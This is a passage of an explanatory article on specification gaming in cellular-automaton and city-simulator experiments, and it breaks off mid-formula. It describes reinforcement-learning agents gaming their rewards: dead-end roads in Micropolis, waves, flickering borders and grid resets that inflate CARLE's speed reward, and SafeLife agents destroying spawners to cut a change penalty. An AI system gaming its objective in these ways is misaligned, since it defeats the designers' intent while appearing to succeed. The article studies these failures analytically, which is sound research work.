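The pattern has 36 live cells, or 56 percent of the board. The dead cell at each of the four places where the gaps cross shares no edge with a live cell, so it wastes its whole area of 2. Eight of the cells just outside the board lie next to a dead cell and waste 1 each. The total waste is therefore 16, and the formula gives the same number of live cells, 32 + 8 − 4 = 36.

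The advantage of edges shrinks as the board grows. OEIS lists exact values for boards with sides up to 53 and a formula accurate to within one for sides of 55 or more.

| Board | Most live cells in a still life | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 36 | 0.563 |
| 16 × 16 | 136 | 0.531 |
| 20 × 20 | 210 | 0.525 |
| 50 × 50 | 1,280 | 0.512 |
| 100 × 100 | 5,060 or 5,061 | 0.506 |

A 20-by-20 board has 2^400 possible states, and finding the densest stable one once took days of computer time, according to the University of Melbourne's *Still Life* page. The same page reports a later method that solves the problem for a board of any size in constant time, and it gives optimal patterns for sides up to 246. In *A complete solution to the Maximum Density Still Life Problem*, Chu and Stuckey (2012) write that minimising waste instead of counting live cells greatly reduced the search. The maxima that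 Chu and colleagues had reported as proven for sides of 30, 32, 35 and 40 were each one live cell too low, according to OEIS.

People working on this problem aim only for density, and they use the problem as a hard test for search methods. Repetitive answers are acceptable to them, and the method for large boards is designed to find periodic solutions.

Any cell that survives a tick had at most three live neighbours, so by Elkies's theorem the survivors never fill more than half of an infinite or wrapping board. The burst of growth Earle hoped for could help an agent reach one half sooner, but such a board can stay more than half full only if new cells keep appearing and others keep dying to make room. The theorem leaves open whether any pattern can do this.

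### A test problem for optical chips

Recent work on chips that compute with light uses a problem closely related to the still-life problem. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits*, Mahlau, Schier and colleagues (2025) divided the space for a chip component into a grid and had a separate agent choose between material and air for each cell. Testing a design required a slow simulation of the light passing through it, so they tuned the settings of most of their algorithms on a faster problem with a similar structure, in which each agent decides whether one cell of a Life board starts alive.

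They wanted a board with as many live cells as possible that was also stable. The program runs Life for a single tick and computes

*S* = (share of cells live at the start) − (share of cells that change).

A random board scored 0.04. A board optimised by BPPO, one of the two algorithms the researchers had developed, scored 0.51.

Working out what each cell adds to the score, before dividing by the number of cells, helps show how good 0.51 is.

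| At the start | After one tick | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| live | live | 1 |
| live | dead | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| dead | live | −1 |
| dead | dead | 0 |

The score is therefore the number of survivors minus the number of births, divided by the size of the board. A live cell that dies counts the same as a cell that was dead all along.

The low score for a random board is about what one would expect. Suppose each cell is live with probability one half. Of the 256 possible arrangements of eight neighbours, 28 have two live cells and 56 have three. A live cell survives in 84 of the 256 cases, and a dead cell comes to life in 56. The expected score is

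½ × 84/256 − ½ × 56/256 ≈ 0.055.

Elkies's theorem limits the score to 0.50 on a board that wraps round, because survivors make up at most half of the cells and births only lower the score. The optimised board scored 0.51, so the test board must have had edges. Mahlau and colleagues don't report the board's size or how they treated its edges.

For a board with edges, the theorem still gives an upper limit. Imagine copies of the board laid out across the plane, with one dead row or column between neighbouring copies so that their live cells never touch. Each copy then takes up (*n* + 1)² cells of the plane, including its share of the gaps. At most half of these can be survivors, so

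*S* ≤ (*n* + 1)²/(2*n*²).

The best possible score is also at least the density of the densest still life, since a still life never changes. It therefore lies between 0.525 and 0.551 on a 20-by-20 board, and between 0.512 and 0.520 on a 50-by-50 board.

The smallest optical design in the paper had 400 cells, the same as a 20-by-20 board. If the Life board was that small, BPPO reached more than 90 percent of the best possible score. If the board was 50 by 50 or larger, BPPO's score was almost the maximum.

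Plain stripes would have done slightly worse than BPPO because they lose their end cells on a board with edges. When *n* is odd and the first and last rows are live, the stripes score (*n* + 1)(*n* − 2)/(2*n*²), which is always below one half. Blocks can do better on a small board. Twenty-five fit in a 14-by-14 square and score 100/196, which also rounds to 0.51.

The algorithm may have been biased towards regular patterns. All its agents share one neural network, which receives a cell's position partly as sine and cosine waves, and these make repeating patterns easy to describe. When the researchers replaced the waves with codes that carried no information about the grid's layout, the final Life boards scored lower. This is weak evidence of a bias towards repetition, because knowing which cells are close together would help with almost any pattern.

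An optimiser could in principle exploit a score that covers only one tick. A board that doesn't change in the first tick never will, because each board fully determines the next. But the optimised board did change a little, and a small disturbance in Life can spread. Someone who needed lasting stability might prefer a slightly emptier board that did not change at all.

Mahlau and colleagues needed a quick preliminary test for their algorithms. A dense, nearly still board met the standard they had set, whether or not it was interesting to look at. They later judged the algorithms on eight optical design tasks, where BPPO beat the usual gradient-based method every time.

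### Populations in Micropolis

Population in a city simulator represents people, so a designer is more likely than in the Game of Life to want something besides a high number. Micropolis is an open-source version of the first SimCity, a game in which the player builds a city on a grid of tiles. The player marks out residential, commercial and industrial zones, which fill with buildings only if they have electricity. Electricity spreads from a power plant through wires and adjacent zones and buildings.

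Much of the simulation works like a cellular automaton, since what happens on a tile depends largely on the tiles around it. Earle describes several of these local effects. A single road tile next to a residential zone will almost always turn low buildings into high-rises, even if the road connects to nothing. A park next to the zone attracts richer residents. Nearby coal plants and polluting industry hold development back.

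Earle's agent usually worked on an empty patch of 16 by 16 tiles. At each step it chose one thing to build and where, and the game then ran for 100 ticks, which gave residents time to arrive before the agent built over their homes. The reward was the city's population plus a bonus for the number of populated zone types.

The agent had practically unlimited money and could not change taxes or the budgets for services. Earle thought a spending limit would mostly punish the agent early in training, when it builds too much and largely at random. The unlimited money does not seem to have been a serious loophole, because most of the populous cities the agent eventually learned to build made a profit from taxes. Earle also thought a tight budget would make the game more strategic, since the agent would have to start small and wait for tax revenue.

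#### One nuclear plant and a field of houses

Early in training, agents learned to place a single nuclear power plant among connected residential zones. This produced stretches of low-density housing whose population kept rising and falling. Agents normally spent a long time at this local optimum, where small changes to their behaviour brought little or no improvement even though a very different city would have scored higher.

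A person could shorten the wait by building alongside the agent during training. The program queues each of the person's builds and carries it out in place of the agent's next randomly chosen action. The learning algorithm treats the build as the agent's own, so the reward that follows makes the agent more or less likely to repeat it. When a person kept placing roads next to the houses, stable high-rise development followed, and the agents seemed to pick up the habit and left the local optimum sooner than others did. This observation is promising but tentative, because Earle made it while testing the feature and does not say how many runs he compared.

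The field of houses scored poorly on the reward and wasn't what the designer wanted, even though it looks degenerate. A road beside each zone would have improved it on both counts. The calm structures in Life had the same two shortcomings, but Earle had seen a better strategy work only in SimCity.

#### Roads that go nowhere

Later in training, the agents filled the map densely with zones of every type, though they tended to avoid industry. They powered most zones by placing them beside zones that already had power, so they needed few wires. They also scattered small cul-de-sacs across the map, so most zones were next to a road tile.

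These roads brought the benefits of a road with little of the usual pollution. Traffic creates pollution, which discourages development, but the agents' roads attracted hardly any traffic. This is probably because of the game's rules, under which traffic can flow between two zones if an unbroken path of road tiles joins them. A short dead end gives the zones beside it the access they need for high-rises but leads to few other places, so a city of dead ends can have tall buildings almost everywhere and very few journeys.

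This is the nearest thing to specification gaming in Earle's experiments, and he writes that the agent "exploits the traffic simulation". Roads in SimCity represent a way to travel, but the game only checks for a road tile next to the zone, and the agent took advantage of that difference. The reward worked as intended, because the population was high by the game's count.

The agent's cul-de-sacs suited one of Earle's aims better than the other. As a game-player, he wanted a large population, and they helped to produce it. But he also hoped to simulate urban growth, and in particular to produce cities with a similar structure at different scales, as urban planners have found in real ones. A city whose roads carry almost nobody is a worse result for that purpose. Earle reports the trick without complaint, and elsewhere he writes that once an agent is playing, the goal becomes finding a way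 through its "often intractable pathologies". He does not say whether he counted the cul-de-sacs among them, so it is unclear from the paper whether he saw them as a failure.

An agent can also game the bonus for variety, which counts types of zone. One small occupied industrial area earns as much of the bonus as a whole industrial district, so the agent can avoid almost all industry without reducing its bonus, which fits the cities Earle describes.

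Earle also set up a puzzle in which population was much harder to raise by a trick. The program placed one to five residential zones and a nuclear plant on the map, and the agents could build only power lines. Their task was to connect the zones, which was the only way to make population grow. The agents still learned some crude habits. If a person placed a wire or two next to a power source, an agent would often continue the line in the same direction until it came near a zone or reached the edge of the map. On large maps, people could use this habit to lead an agent away from the nearest zone. The reward fitted the task well, so these mistakes reflected the agents' lack of skill.

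#### Booms and collapses on larger maps

The agents could keep a population steady on small maps, but on larger ones it swung sharply. Earle attributes the swings to the agents' failure to manage demand, the game's measure of outside interest in each type of development. Demand depends on the balance of zones across the whole city, so habits that work around a single tile may not be enough to manage it. In one run, an agent trained on 16-by-16 maps was given a 32-by-32 map, and its city alternated between crowded and abandoned. A person had deleted some power plants during that run, which may have contributed to the swings.

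The population swings did not exploit the reward, because the agent is rewarded for the current population at every step and each collapse lowers that reward. The agent had trained on one map size and could not fully apply what it learned to another. On larger maps, agents also sometimes built in only one small part or left large areas without electricity, both of which lower the population.

Deliberate damage sometimes improved the city. When a person bulldozed the power plants of a finished city, the agent was likely to add zones and roads and connect more of the city to the grid before it built a new plant and settled down again. Unlike the help with roads during training, which could change what the agent learned, this damage came after training and changed only the map. The agent had evidently already learned how to build a larger, better city, but used that ability only when the map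 changed.

### Magnasanti

A human player who also pursued a high population built a far more extreme city. Vincent Ocasla, then an architecture student in the Philippines, spent several years planning and building Magnasanti, a city of about six million people in SimCity 3000, a later game in the series. He made it public around 2010. He worked out an efficient layout and repeated it across the map, much as the densest stable boards in Life repeat a few small arrangements. The city had no fire stations, schools or hospitals, and its air was badly polluted.

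Earle's agents and Ocasla both tried to maximise population, and both exploited how little the game requires of a place before people will live there. The agents had no other information about what a city is for. Ocasla chose the metric himself and knew what it left out, and he presented the residents' misery as necessary for the record and as a comment on real cities. Magnasanti would be a textbook degenerate structure if he had been trying to build a good place to live.

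## Agents rewarded for motion in Carle's Game

Earle's Life agents earned the same reward for a live cell whether its pattern moved or stayed still. Q. Tyrell Davis wanted agents that would make moving patterns. His simulator CARLE (Cellular Automata Reinforcement Learning Environment), which he released in 2021, runs any of the 262,144 Life-like rules on a wrapping grid, 128 by 128 cells by default. Before every tick, the agent toggles cells only within a central square called the action area, 64 by 64 cells by default. If the agent toggles every cell in the action area at once, CARLE treats this as a reset and clears the whole grid.

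Davis built CARLE for Carle's Game, a contest to train agents that find interesting patterns. The simulator provides no reward of its own, so entrants had to choose one as part of the challenge, and Davis supplied several reward wrappers as examples. One wrapper rewards speed, and Davis hoped it would lead agents to rediscover gliders and other spaceships. He thought this an attractive first step because human explorers of Life had begun the same way.

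### The speed reward

The wrapper tracks the centre of mass of the live cells, which is their average position. Write *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the positions of the *n* live cells, measured from the middle of the grid. The centre of mass is

*c* = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*

and, if distance means straight-line distance, the reward for each step is how far the centre has moved:

*R*ₜ = |*c*ₜ₊₁ − *c*ₜ|

Blocks and blinkers get no reward because their centres don't move, even though a blinker rotates. A Life glider has a net diagonal speed of √2/4, or about 0.35 cells per tick. Its centre zigzags slightly, moving 0.40 cells on one tick and 0.45 on the next, so its reward averages about 0.42.

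An agent that can edit the board can move the centre of mass more easily by drawing a cell on the left, erasing it, and drawing another on the right. This is presumably why the wrapper ignores the positions of cells inside the action area, so that a pattern earns no reward until it leaves that area.

*Carle's Game* describes this treatment in two ways. In the main text, the wrapper counts every live cell inside the area as if it were at the middle of the grid, (0, 0). In the caption to a plot of a glider's reward, the wrapper ignores those cells, but in a later caption, about the agents' exploits, it again places them at (0, 0). The two versions give nearly the same result for a lone glider, but they differ when some live cells are inside the area and others are outside. With 20 live cells inside and one outside, 33 cells from the middle, the centre of mass is 33 cells from the middle if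 the wrapper ignores the 20, but only 33/21, or about 1.6 cells, if it places them at the middle.

In both versions, the centre of mass jumps when live cells cross the border. A glider heading for a corner of the grid produces no reward while it is inside the action area. As it leaves, its centre appears to jump about 45 cells in a few ticks, which produces as much reward as the next hundred ticks of actual travel.

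A similar spike occurs at the outer edge. The grid wraps round but the coordinates do not, so a glider that leaves at one corner and comes back at the opposite one seems to have crossed the entire board. A glider that keeps going round the default grid on a diagonal through the middle would take 512 ticks per lap. Each lap would earn about 108 for ordinary travel outside the action area and at least 270 for the apparent jumps. More than two-thirds of the reward for the behaviour Davis wanted would therefore be a measurement artefact.

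### Waves, flickering cells and resets

Davis trained his agents with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of candidates at random around a current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess towards the ones that did well. The score combined the speed reward with a bonus for novelty. The grid ran under B368/S245, a rule also called Morley or Move, which has its own gliders.

Two of the agents, CARLA and HARLI, choose new edits at every step. CARLA's policy, the procedure that turns its observations into edits, is a cellular automaton whose cells take continuous values. HARLI's policy is similar, but it changes its own parameters during the run. It does this using Hebbian rules, which adjust the strength of a connection according to the activity at its two ends. Evolution selects these rules. Both agents found ways to earn high rewards from the jumps without needing to make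 a glider.

One way agents earned the reward for motion was to send out a wave. The agent switches on a straight line of cells along the border of the action area. Under any rule with B3, dead cells just outside the border come to life if they touch three cells of the line, and the new line produces another one beyond it. The front advances one cell per tick, which is the maximum speed in the automaton and is called the speed of light.

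An agent can earn reward almost at once by drawing a line of 64 cells along one side of the default action area. After one tick, under either Life or Morley, 62 live cells lie just outside the border, 32.5 cells from the middle, and 124 lie inside. If the inside cells are treated as lying at (0, 0), the centre of mass has moved a third of the way to the outer line, or 10.8 cells. A glider takes about 25 ticks to produce the same reward. The advancing front then loses one cell from each end on every tick, so it shrinks to nothing at about the edge of the grid.

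The agents also learned to keep toggling cells near the border, so that live cells continually appeared and disappeared just outside it. Davis calls this a chaotic boundary. Each change shifts the centre of mass a little, unless the outside cells happen to balance around the middle, so the agent keeps earning small rewards.

HARLI's third source of reward was the reset. When HARLI toggled every cell and cleared the grid, the wrapper moved the centre of mass back to the middle and rewarded the agent for the distance.

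If the centre of mass is 40 cells from the middle when HARLI resets, the reward for that step is 40. A glider averaging 0.42 per tick would need about 94 ticks to match it. Davis reports that waves and resets together could produce an average reward ten times that of a common Life glider, or about 4.2 per tick on this measure. The wrapper also gives at least 40 for the outward trip, so HARLI can reach that average with one round trip every 19 ticks. If only resets were rewarded, it would need a reset of this size every nine or ten ticks.

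An agent could get an even higher reward with a quicker cycle, drawing the line of 64 cells on one tick, resetting on the next, and repeating. The centre of mass would then move 10.8 cells every tick, about 25 times a glider's average. So HARLI, whose reward also included the novelty bonus, probably had not found the best exploit available.

The agent is rewarded both when the centre moves out and when it comes back, because the reward counts distance and ignores direction. SafeLife instead rewards the change in the value of the board, so a change that the agent later undoes adds nothing to the total. If Davis had rewarded the change in the centre's distance from the middle, a wave followed by a reset would have produced no net reward, but neither would a glider that had gone all the way round.

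This is easier to call specification gaming than anything Earle's agents did, because Davis calls the strategies reward hacking and "frustratingly unintended", and he had stated his intention beforehand. In a blog post, Carle's Game's *Update 2021-04-05* (2021), he described some of the wrappers as meant to correlate with the appearance of gliders, guns and puffers (spaceships that leave a trail of debris).

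An even earlier Carle's Game project page, *An Open-Ended Challenge in Simple Complexity, Exploration, and Machine Creativity*, lists possible measures for the contest, including the speed of the centre of mass "without toggling cells in the action space". That condition would have ruled out resets and flickering cells, which both depend on repeated toggling, but not a single wave, since the agent can draw the line and then leave it alone. The wrapper Davis released protected against movement inside the action area but not against an agent that kept causing changes just outside it.

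### Editing once and editing continuously

The third agent, Toggle, did find gliders. It has no policy in the usual sense. CMA-ES directly chooses a set of cells, Toggle switches them on at the first step, and the automaton then runs undisturbed. With the same combination of rewards and the same rule, the search found several patterns that emit a glider and one that produces a puffer.

Toggle could not use most of the exploits. Resetting the grid at the first step has no effect because the grid is already empty. Making cells flicker requires flipping them repeatedly, which Toggle could not do. It could have started a wave by drawing a line at the border, but only once. To keep earning reward after that, it needed a pattern that moved by itself.

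This comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of continuous editing. Toggle is also a bare pattern, while CARLA and HARLI are networks that respond to their observations, and a search may find some solutions more easily in one form than in the other. The paper also gives examples of each agent's behaviour but no success rates. The mechanism is still clear enough, because a reset earns reward only if there is something to clear, and a chaotic boundary lasts only while the agent maintains it.

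Toggle's restriction made the search harder. In preliminary runs with the speed reward alone, small populations of candidates often got stuck at local optima and never found a moving pattern. Most patterns that stay inside the action area earn exactly zero reward, so the search has little information about which ones are closer to a glider. CARLA and HARLI had an easier start because any change that put a few live cells over the border immediately earned some reward.

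The example submissions in *Carle's Game* include a search for initial patterns that produce moving objects under the Morley rule, and HARLI, which the paper advertises as having found a high-scoring "reward hack".

### A reward for reaching a corner

Davis also tested a reward for growing in a chosen direction. Each live cell in the top left corner of the grid, or along the diagonal from the action area to that corner, earns one point per tick. Each live cell in either right-hand corner loses a point.

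He used Toggle again, under B3/S245678. A live cell survives under this rule unless it has zero, one or three live neighbours, so patterns tend to grow, and the hard part is making them grow mostly in one direction. In four of five runs, the search found a pattern with a positive total, which reached at least some of the rewarded cells and mostly avoided the penalised ones.

Davis asked for live cells in particular places and got them, which was the purpose of the reward. The metric measures its target directly, whereas the centre of mass was a proxy for the presence of a spaceship. However, a designer has to know in advance where the cells should go, so the metric is of little use for finding patterns that nobody has thought of.

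### Rewards for novelty and surprise

A designer can avoid describing the target by rewarding the agent for boards unlike those it has seen before. CARLE includes two wrappers that do this, and both use a neural network's error as the reward. An autoencoder compresses the board and tries to reconstruct it. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another, which is random and never changes. Both errors are large for unfamiliar boards and shrink with repetition, so an oscillator's reward fades over a few hundred ticks.

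The two wrappers respond differently when a Morley puffer leaves one side of the grid and reappears on the other, which is normal under the automaton's rules. The autoencoder applies the same small filters everywhere, so its error does not depend on where the puffer is. The distillation networks end in layers that give every position its own weights, so the reward jumps when the puffer appears in a new place, even though its behaviour has not changed.

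Rewarding disorder is a larger problem. On the early project page, Davis compared a hand-made oscillator with a policy that toggled about 2 percent of the cells in the action area at random on every tick. The random policy earned more reward from both wrappers, though its reward also declined somewhat with experience. He concluded that both wrappers give more reward for complex chaos and do not measure qualities people like, such as economy and symmetry.

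The reward that random network distillation gives for Gosper's glider gun declines as the gun keeps firing. It rises again when the first gliders wrap around the grid, hit the gun and wreck it. An agent rewarded for novelty would therefore have no reason to protect the gun with an eater, though someone who admired the gun would.

Davis added two more wrappers after the paper, in the Carle's Game *Update 2021-07-27* (2021). PredictionBonus trains a network to predict the current board from an earlier one, five ticks back in his demonstration, and gives more reward as the predictions improve. SurpriseBonus rewards prediction error instead. He tried both on patterns he had placed by hand, so the results show which boards get the most reward but not what an agent would learn.

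With PredictionBonus, the reward for a lone glider rose as the network learned to predict it, then levelled off. The reward fell when Davis added an acorn, a small Life pattern that takes a very long time to settle. It recovered once the acorn had turned into a field of still lifes and oscillators, but a single glider on an otherwise empty board produced a higher reward. An agent could therefore earn a high reward by watching one glider go round the board forever, which Davis says most humans would find boring.

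The glider has an advantage because most of the board around it is empty. A network predicts dead cells almost perfectly, and its errors are concentrated on and around live cells. These errors lower the reward even when the prediction would round to the right answer. By the same reasoning, an empty board should score at least as well as a glider, and an agent in CARLE can clear the board with a single reset.

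SurpriseBonus has the opposite weakness, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction error may find a source of unpredictable noise, such as a television showing static, and never leave it. Life is deterministic, but a chaotic board is hard enough to predict that it has much the same effect.

The wrapper can also reward an agent for a board that does not change. Under a rule that produces coral-like growth, Davis saw the surprise reward stay high long after the pattern had stopped moving, apparently because a board with many live cells produces more error. His network updated after every 16 observations, and when he reduced that to two, the reward never dropped. The update interval, which is unrelated to the goal, could therefore determine whether the wrapper rewarded an agent indefinitely for a static board.

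Davis suggested, as future work, combining the prediction and surprise rewards, with weights that changed during training so that the agent explored first and experimented later. This would not obviously remove either problem, because the agent could still exploit each reward while its weight was high.

### Human judges

The paper's introduction warns that agents tend to exploit loopholes. Davis argues there that designing an unhackable reward may take so much work that it defeats the point of letting an agent learn for itself. He prefers rewards that the agent learns or generates internally, such as those for novelty. His own demonstrations weaken the case for these rewards as a solution to reward hacking. With such rewards, the designer doesn't have to specify a glider, but they measure how badly a network predicts or reconstructs a board, and chaos raises that error more easily than an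 ingenious machine does.

Davis used human judges for the contest. In the April blog post he described an automatic evaluation that combined four wrappers and ran each agent for 1,024 steps under each of five rules. Three runs of a random policy scored 0.268, 0.301 and 0.269 per step. The highest score was 12 percent above the lowest even though the policy learned nothing, so a modest lead would be weak evidence that an agent was better. Davis decided it would be wrong to rank an agent that scored high "on arbitrary proxy metrics" above one that had discovered an exciting new puffer. He kept the metrics to help judges explore what an agent had done and to break ties.

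Anyone could be a judge. Each judge ranked up to four entries, which received 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a point in order of rank. The rules let judges consider the whole submission, including the code, the videos and the ideas behind it, and good ideas counted even if they had not worked. A judge could therefore reasonably have voted for HARLI and its reward hack, since an exploit that is worthless as a glider may still be an interesting thing for a machine to find.

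Voting also comes too late to train most agents. People can vote on finished entries, but an evolutionary search needs a score for every candidate, and people cannot watch them all. Carle's Game does include a program for interactive evolution, in which a person's preferences guide the search directly. This removes the proxy but makes the search much slower.

The contest was part of the IEEE Conference on Games, which met online in August 2021. Davis first set a deadline of 30 July, then extended it to the competition session on 20 August. There was no cash prize, but he promised T-shirts to the first ten participants and joked, less than a month before the session, that anyone who entered would be one of them. He expected to name a winner during the conference, but the project's README names none, and the only submissions it describes are his own two examples. With no reported contest result,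 his case for human judging rests on argument and on the failures of the metrics.

Davis later worked with Josh Bongard on continuous cellular automata, whose cells take a range of values instead of two. They presented two papers on the subject at the 2022 Conference on Artificial Life. *Your Universal Cellular Automata*, the page for Davis's software library, shows gliders that evolutionary search found under continuous rules.

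## Penalties for side effects in SafeLife

SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the non-profit Partnership on AI released in 2019, fills the board with patterns that an agent can damage on the way to its goal, whereas agents in Carle's Game had nothing on the board to break. The reward does not account for the damage. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to know whether an agent could reach its goal without disturbing anything else, even if it had no list of what to avoid. They also tried a simple penalty for changing the board, but on some boards agents lowered the penalty by doing more damage.

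The test boards in *SafeLife 1.0* have 26 by 26 cells and wrap round at the edges. At each step, the agent can move one cell, or create or destroy a live cell next to it. The agent should remove red cells and create live cells on blue squares, while green patterns are neutral. Some boards also contain spawners, which bring neighbouring cells to life at random and so produce an endless supply of yellow patterns. The agent must complete at least half of its task before it can leave through the exit.

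### Points for the state of the board

The agent gets one point for each red cell it removes, three for each live cell it adds to a blue square, and one for reaching the exit. Because the reward is the change in the board's value, the agent loses those points if red cells return or live cells on blue squares die.

Suppose the designers had instead paid three points every time the agent filled a blue square and deducted nothing afterwards. The agent could fill a square, empty it and fill it again, collecting 1,500 points from one cell in 1,000 steps. SafeLife's deductions close this loophole, and discounting does not reopen it. With the discount factor of 0.97 that the designers used, filling the square once and leaving it is worth 3, while filling and emptying it on alternate steps for ever is worth

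3 − 3(0.97) + 3(0.97)² − … = 3/1.97 ≈ 1.52.

The deductions made training harder because once an agent has achieved a lot, exploring puts those achievements at risk, and its gains and losses tend to cancel out. With lower discount factors, agents protected what they had achieved and often got stuck beside unstable patterns that their presence kept frozen.

### Measuring the damage

To measure side effects, the program runs the same board twice, once with the agent acting and once with it doing nothing. After the episode, it runs both boards for another 1,000 ticks and records how much of that time each cell spends in a given state, such as a live green cell. This gives two maps of average density. The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between them, which is the least total movement of density needed to turn one map into the other.

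Moving one cell's worth of density by *r* horizontal and vertical steps costs

*d*(*r*) = tanh(*r*/5),

which is about 0.2 for one step and approaches 1 for long distances. If one map has more density than the other, removing the excess costs 1 per cell. Shifting a green block one cell sideways therefore costs 0.76, because two of its four cells' worth of density has to move two steps. Rebuilding the block ten cells away costs about 3.8, and destroying it costs 4.

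Averaging over time keeps the score from depending on trivial differences in timing. A blinker's middle cell has a density of 1 and the four cells around it have a density of one half, whichever way the blinker was pointing when the episode ended. Random patterns are harder to compare because two runs of the same spawner never match exactly. An agent that touches no yellow cells therefore still gets a side-effect score of about 0.1 for yellow cells, where 1 is the maximum possible damage.

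The designers kept this measure out of training because an agent trained on the test score might learn to protect only the cells that the test counts, which in the first version's main safety score were the green ones. *SafeLife*, Partnership on AI's page for a later version of the benchmark, explains that people often notice a side effect only after it has happened, so a designer cannot list them all in the reward. Researchers may add any penalty during training, as long as it applies to every type of cell.

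### Agents trained without a penalty

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents on the task reward alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On static boards, the agent that built patterns completed 48 percent of its task and did 35 percent of the maximum damage to green patterns. The agent that removed patterns completed 76 percent and did 27 percent of the maximum damage. Early in training, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents became more efficient but no safer.

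Some of the damage helped the agents complete their tasks. *Introducing SafeLife*, Partnership on AI's post announcing the project, describes an agent that learned to put two-by-two blocks on blue squares, which was easier after it destroyed the green pattern next to them. Another learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disturb everything, since the patterns in that task tend to collapse when anything touches them. Even an agent acting at random could clear the red cells this way, though much more slowly.

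This damage resulted from an omission in the reward. The agents had removed red cells and filled blue squares, so the points measured the task correctly. The designers deliberately left green patterns out of the reward, because protecting them would have made the experiment trivial. The agents had not found a way to score without doing the work, so the damage counts as specification gaming only if the definition is stretched to include any result nobody wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) also lists side effects and reward hacking as separate problems.

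### A charge for every changed cell

The penalty that Wainwright and Eckersley tried charges the agent an amount *λ* whenever a cell changes from its starting state and refunds it if the cell changes back. Cells that contain the agent or its goals are exempt. If *D*(*s*) is the number of other cells that differ from the starting board, the full reward is

*R*ₜ = [*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)] − *λ*[*D*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *D*(*s*ₜ)].

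On a static board, this penalty is a reasonable proxy for harmlessness because the agent caused every change that is penalised.

| *λ* | Building: task completed | Building: green damage | Removing: task completed | Removing: green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
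| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The penalty reduced damage, but task performance generally fell as the penalty grew. These figures come from one trained agent for each task and penalty size, which played each of 100 levels ten times. They don't measure how much results would vary between agents trained in the same way, so small differences, such as the slight improvement in removal between penalties of 1.5 and 2.0, may be due to chance.

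On boards with spawners, the proxy can reward destruction. Suppose a spawner would keep about 30 yellow cells alive in a region that started empty. An agent that leaves the spawner alone loses about 30*λ* points, while one that destroys it and clears away the yellow cells loses only *λ*, for the missing spawner. With *λ* at 0.5, destroying the spawner saves about 14.5 points, as much as the agent would earn by removing 14 or 15 red cells.

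In the Partnership's example, an agent trained with a small penalty quickly destroyed the spawners and only then went after the red cells. It was careless with the green patterns, having learned to pay more attention to the yellow ones. The measurements for boards with spawners show the same behaviour most clearly in the removal task:

| *λ* | Building: task completed | Building: green damage | Building: yellow damage | Removing: task completed | Removing: green damage | Removing: yellow damage |
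|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, yellow damage in the removal task was no higher than random variation would produce. With a penalty of 0.5, it rose to 0.91, close to the maximum. Green damage fell from 0.28 to 0.23, so anyone looking only at the main safety score would have concluded that the penalty made the agent slightly safer. The score in a later release also counts damage to spawners.

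The building task gives much weaker support. Yellow damage there stayed at the level of random variation until the penalty reached 1.5, and then rose only to 0.27. *SafeLife 1.0* does not explain the difference. Removal agents may learn early to destroy things efficiently, and the penalty may then give them a new target.

Destroying spawners is specification gaming. The designers penalised differences from the starting board because they wanted agents to leave things alone, and the agents reduced the penalty by permanently shutting down part of the board. The resulting quiet board is a degenerate structure that counts as undisturbed under the penalty because the agent has removed the source of change. Wainwright and Eckersley regarded this as a failure, but they write that they had not expected the penalty to do well on changing boards. The Partnership's post calls it "not a good way to measure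 side effects", but an easy one that illustrates the weaknesses of such penalties. Both statements were published with the results, so they are not independent evidence of what anyone predicted beforehand.

The penalty also made agents stay longer on a board. In the removal task with spawners, raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 increased the average episode from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. During training, the exit led straight to another level, where new yellow patterns would soon bring a burst of penalties. Wainwright and Eckersley say that this discouraged agents from starting new levels.

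At the highest penalties, agents did almost nothing. In the removal task with spawners, green damage and task completion were both 0.01 at a penalty of 1.5. This inaction is better explained as a failure to learn than as another exploit. An agent that never acts breaks nothing, but on a board with spawners it is still penalised for all the yellow growth. Even on a static board, a skilful agent could earn more by completing its task without damage, since the goal cells are exempt from the penalty. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, the apparently random penalties from spawners drowned out the reward for the task.

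The same thing happened in a navigation task, where the agent only had to reach the exit. Fragile green oscillators and robust yellow patterns blocked the way, and a safe agent would have gone through the yellow ones, which soon grow back. Without a penalty, the agent reached the exit in 64 percent of attempts and did 62 percent of the maximum damage to the green patterns. A penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate to 6.7 percent, and 0.2 cut it to 3.4 percent. Green damage rose to 65 percent at the first penalty and 75 percent at the second.

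One fix is to compare the board with a copy in which the agent does nothing, and a later release of SafeLife includes this option. This avoids penalising changes that would have happened without the agent, but it requires a second simulation, and two runs of a random process diverge whatever the agent does. *SafeLife 1.0* also raises the concern that an agent might undo the good it has done to return the board to the state it would have reached without the agent.

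### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal, rather than for how many cells it changes. Destroying a green pattern permanently rules out some possibilities, but pushing a crate aside does not, because the agent can push it back.

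Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward that an agent could collect for the other goal, called the auxiliary goal, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then acted as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. With one auxiliary goal, the reward is

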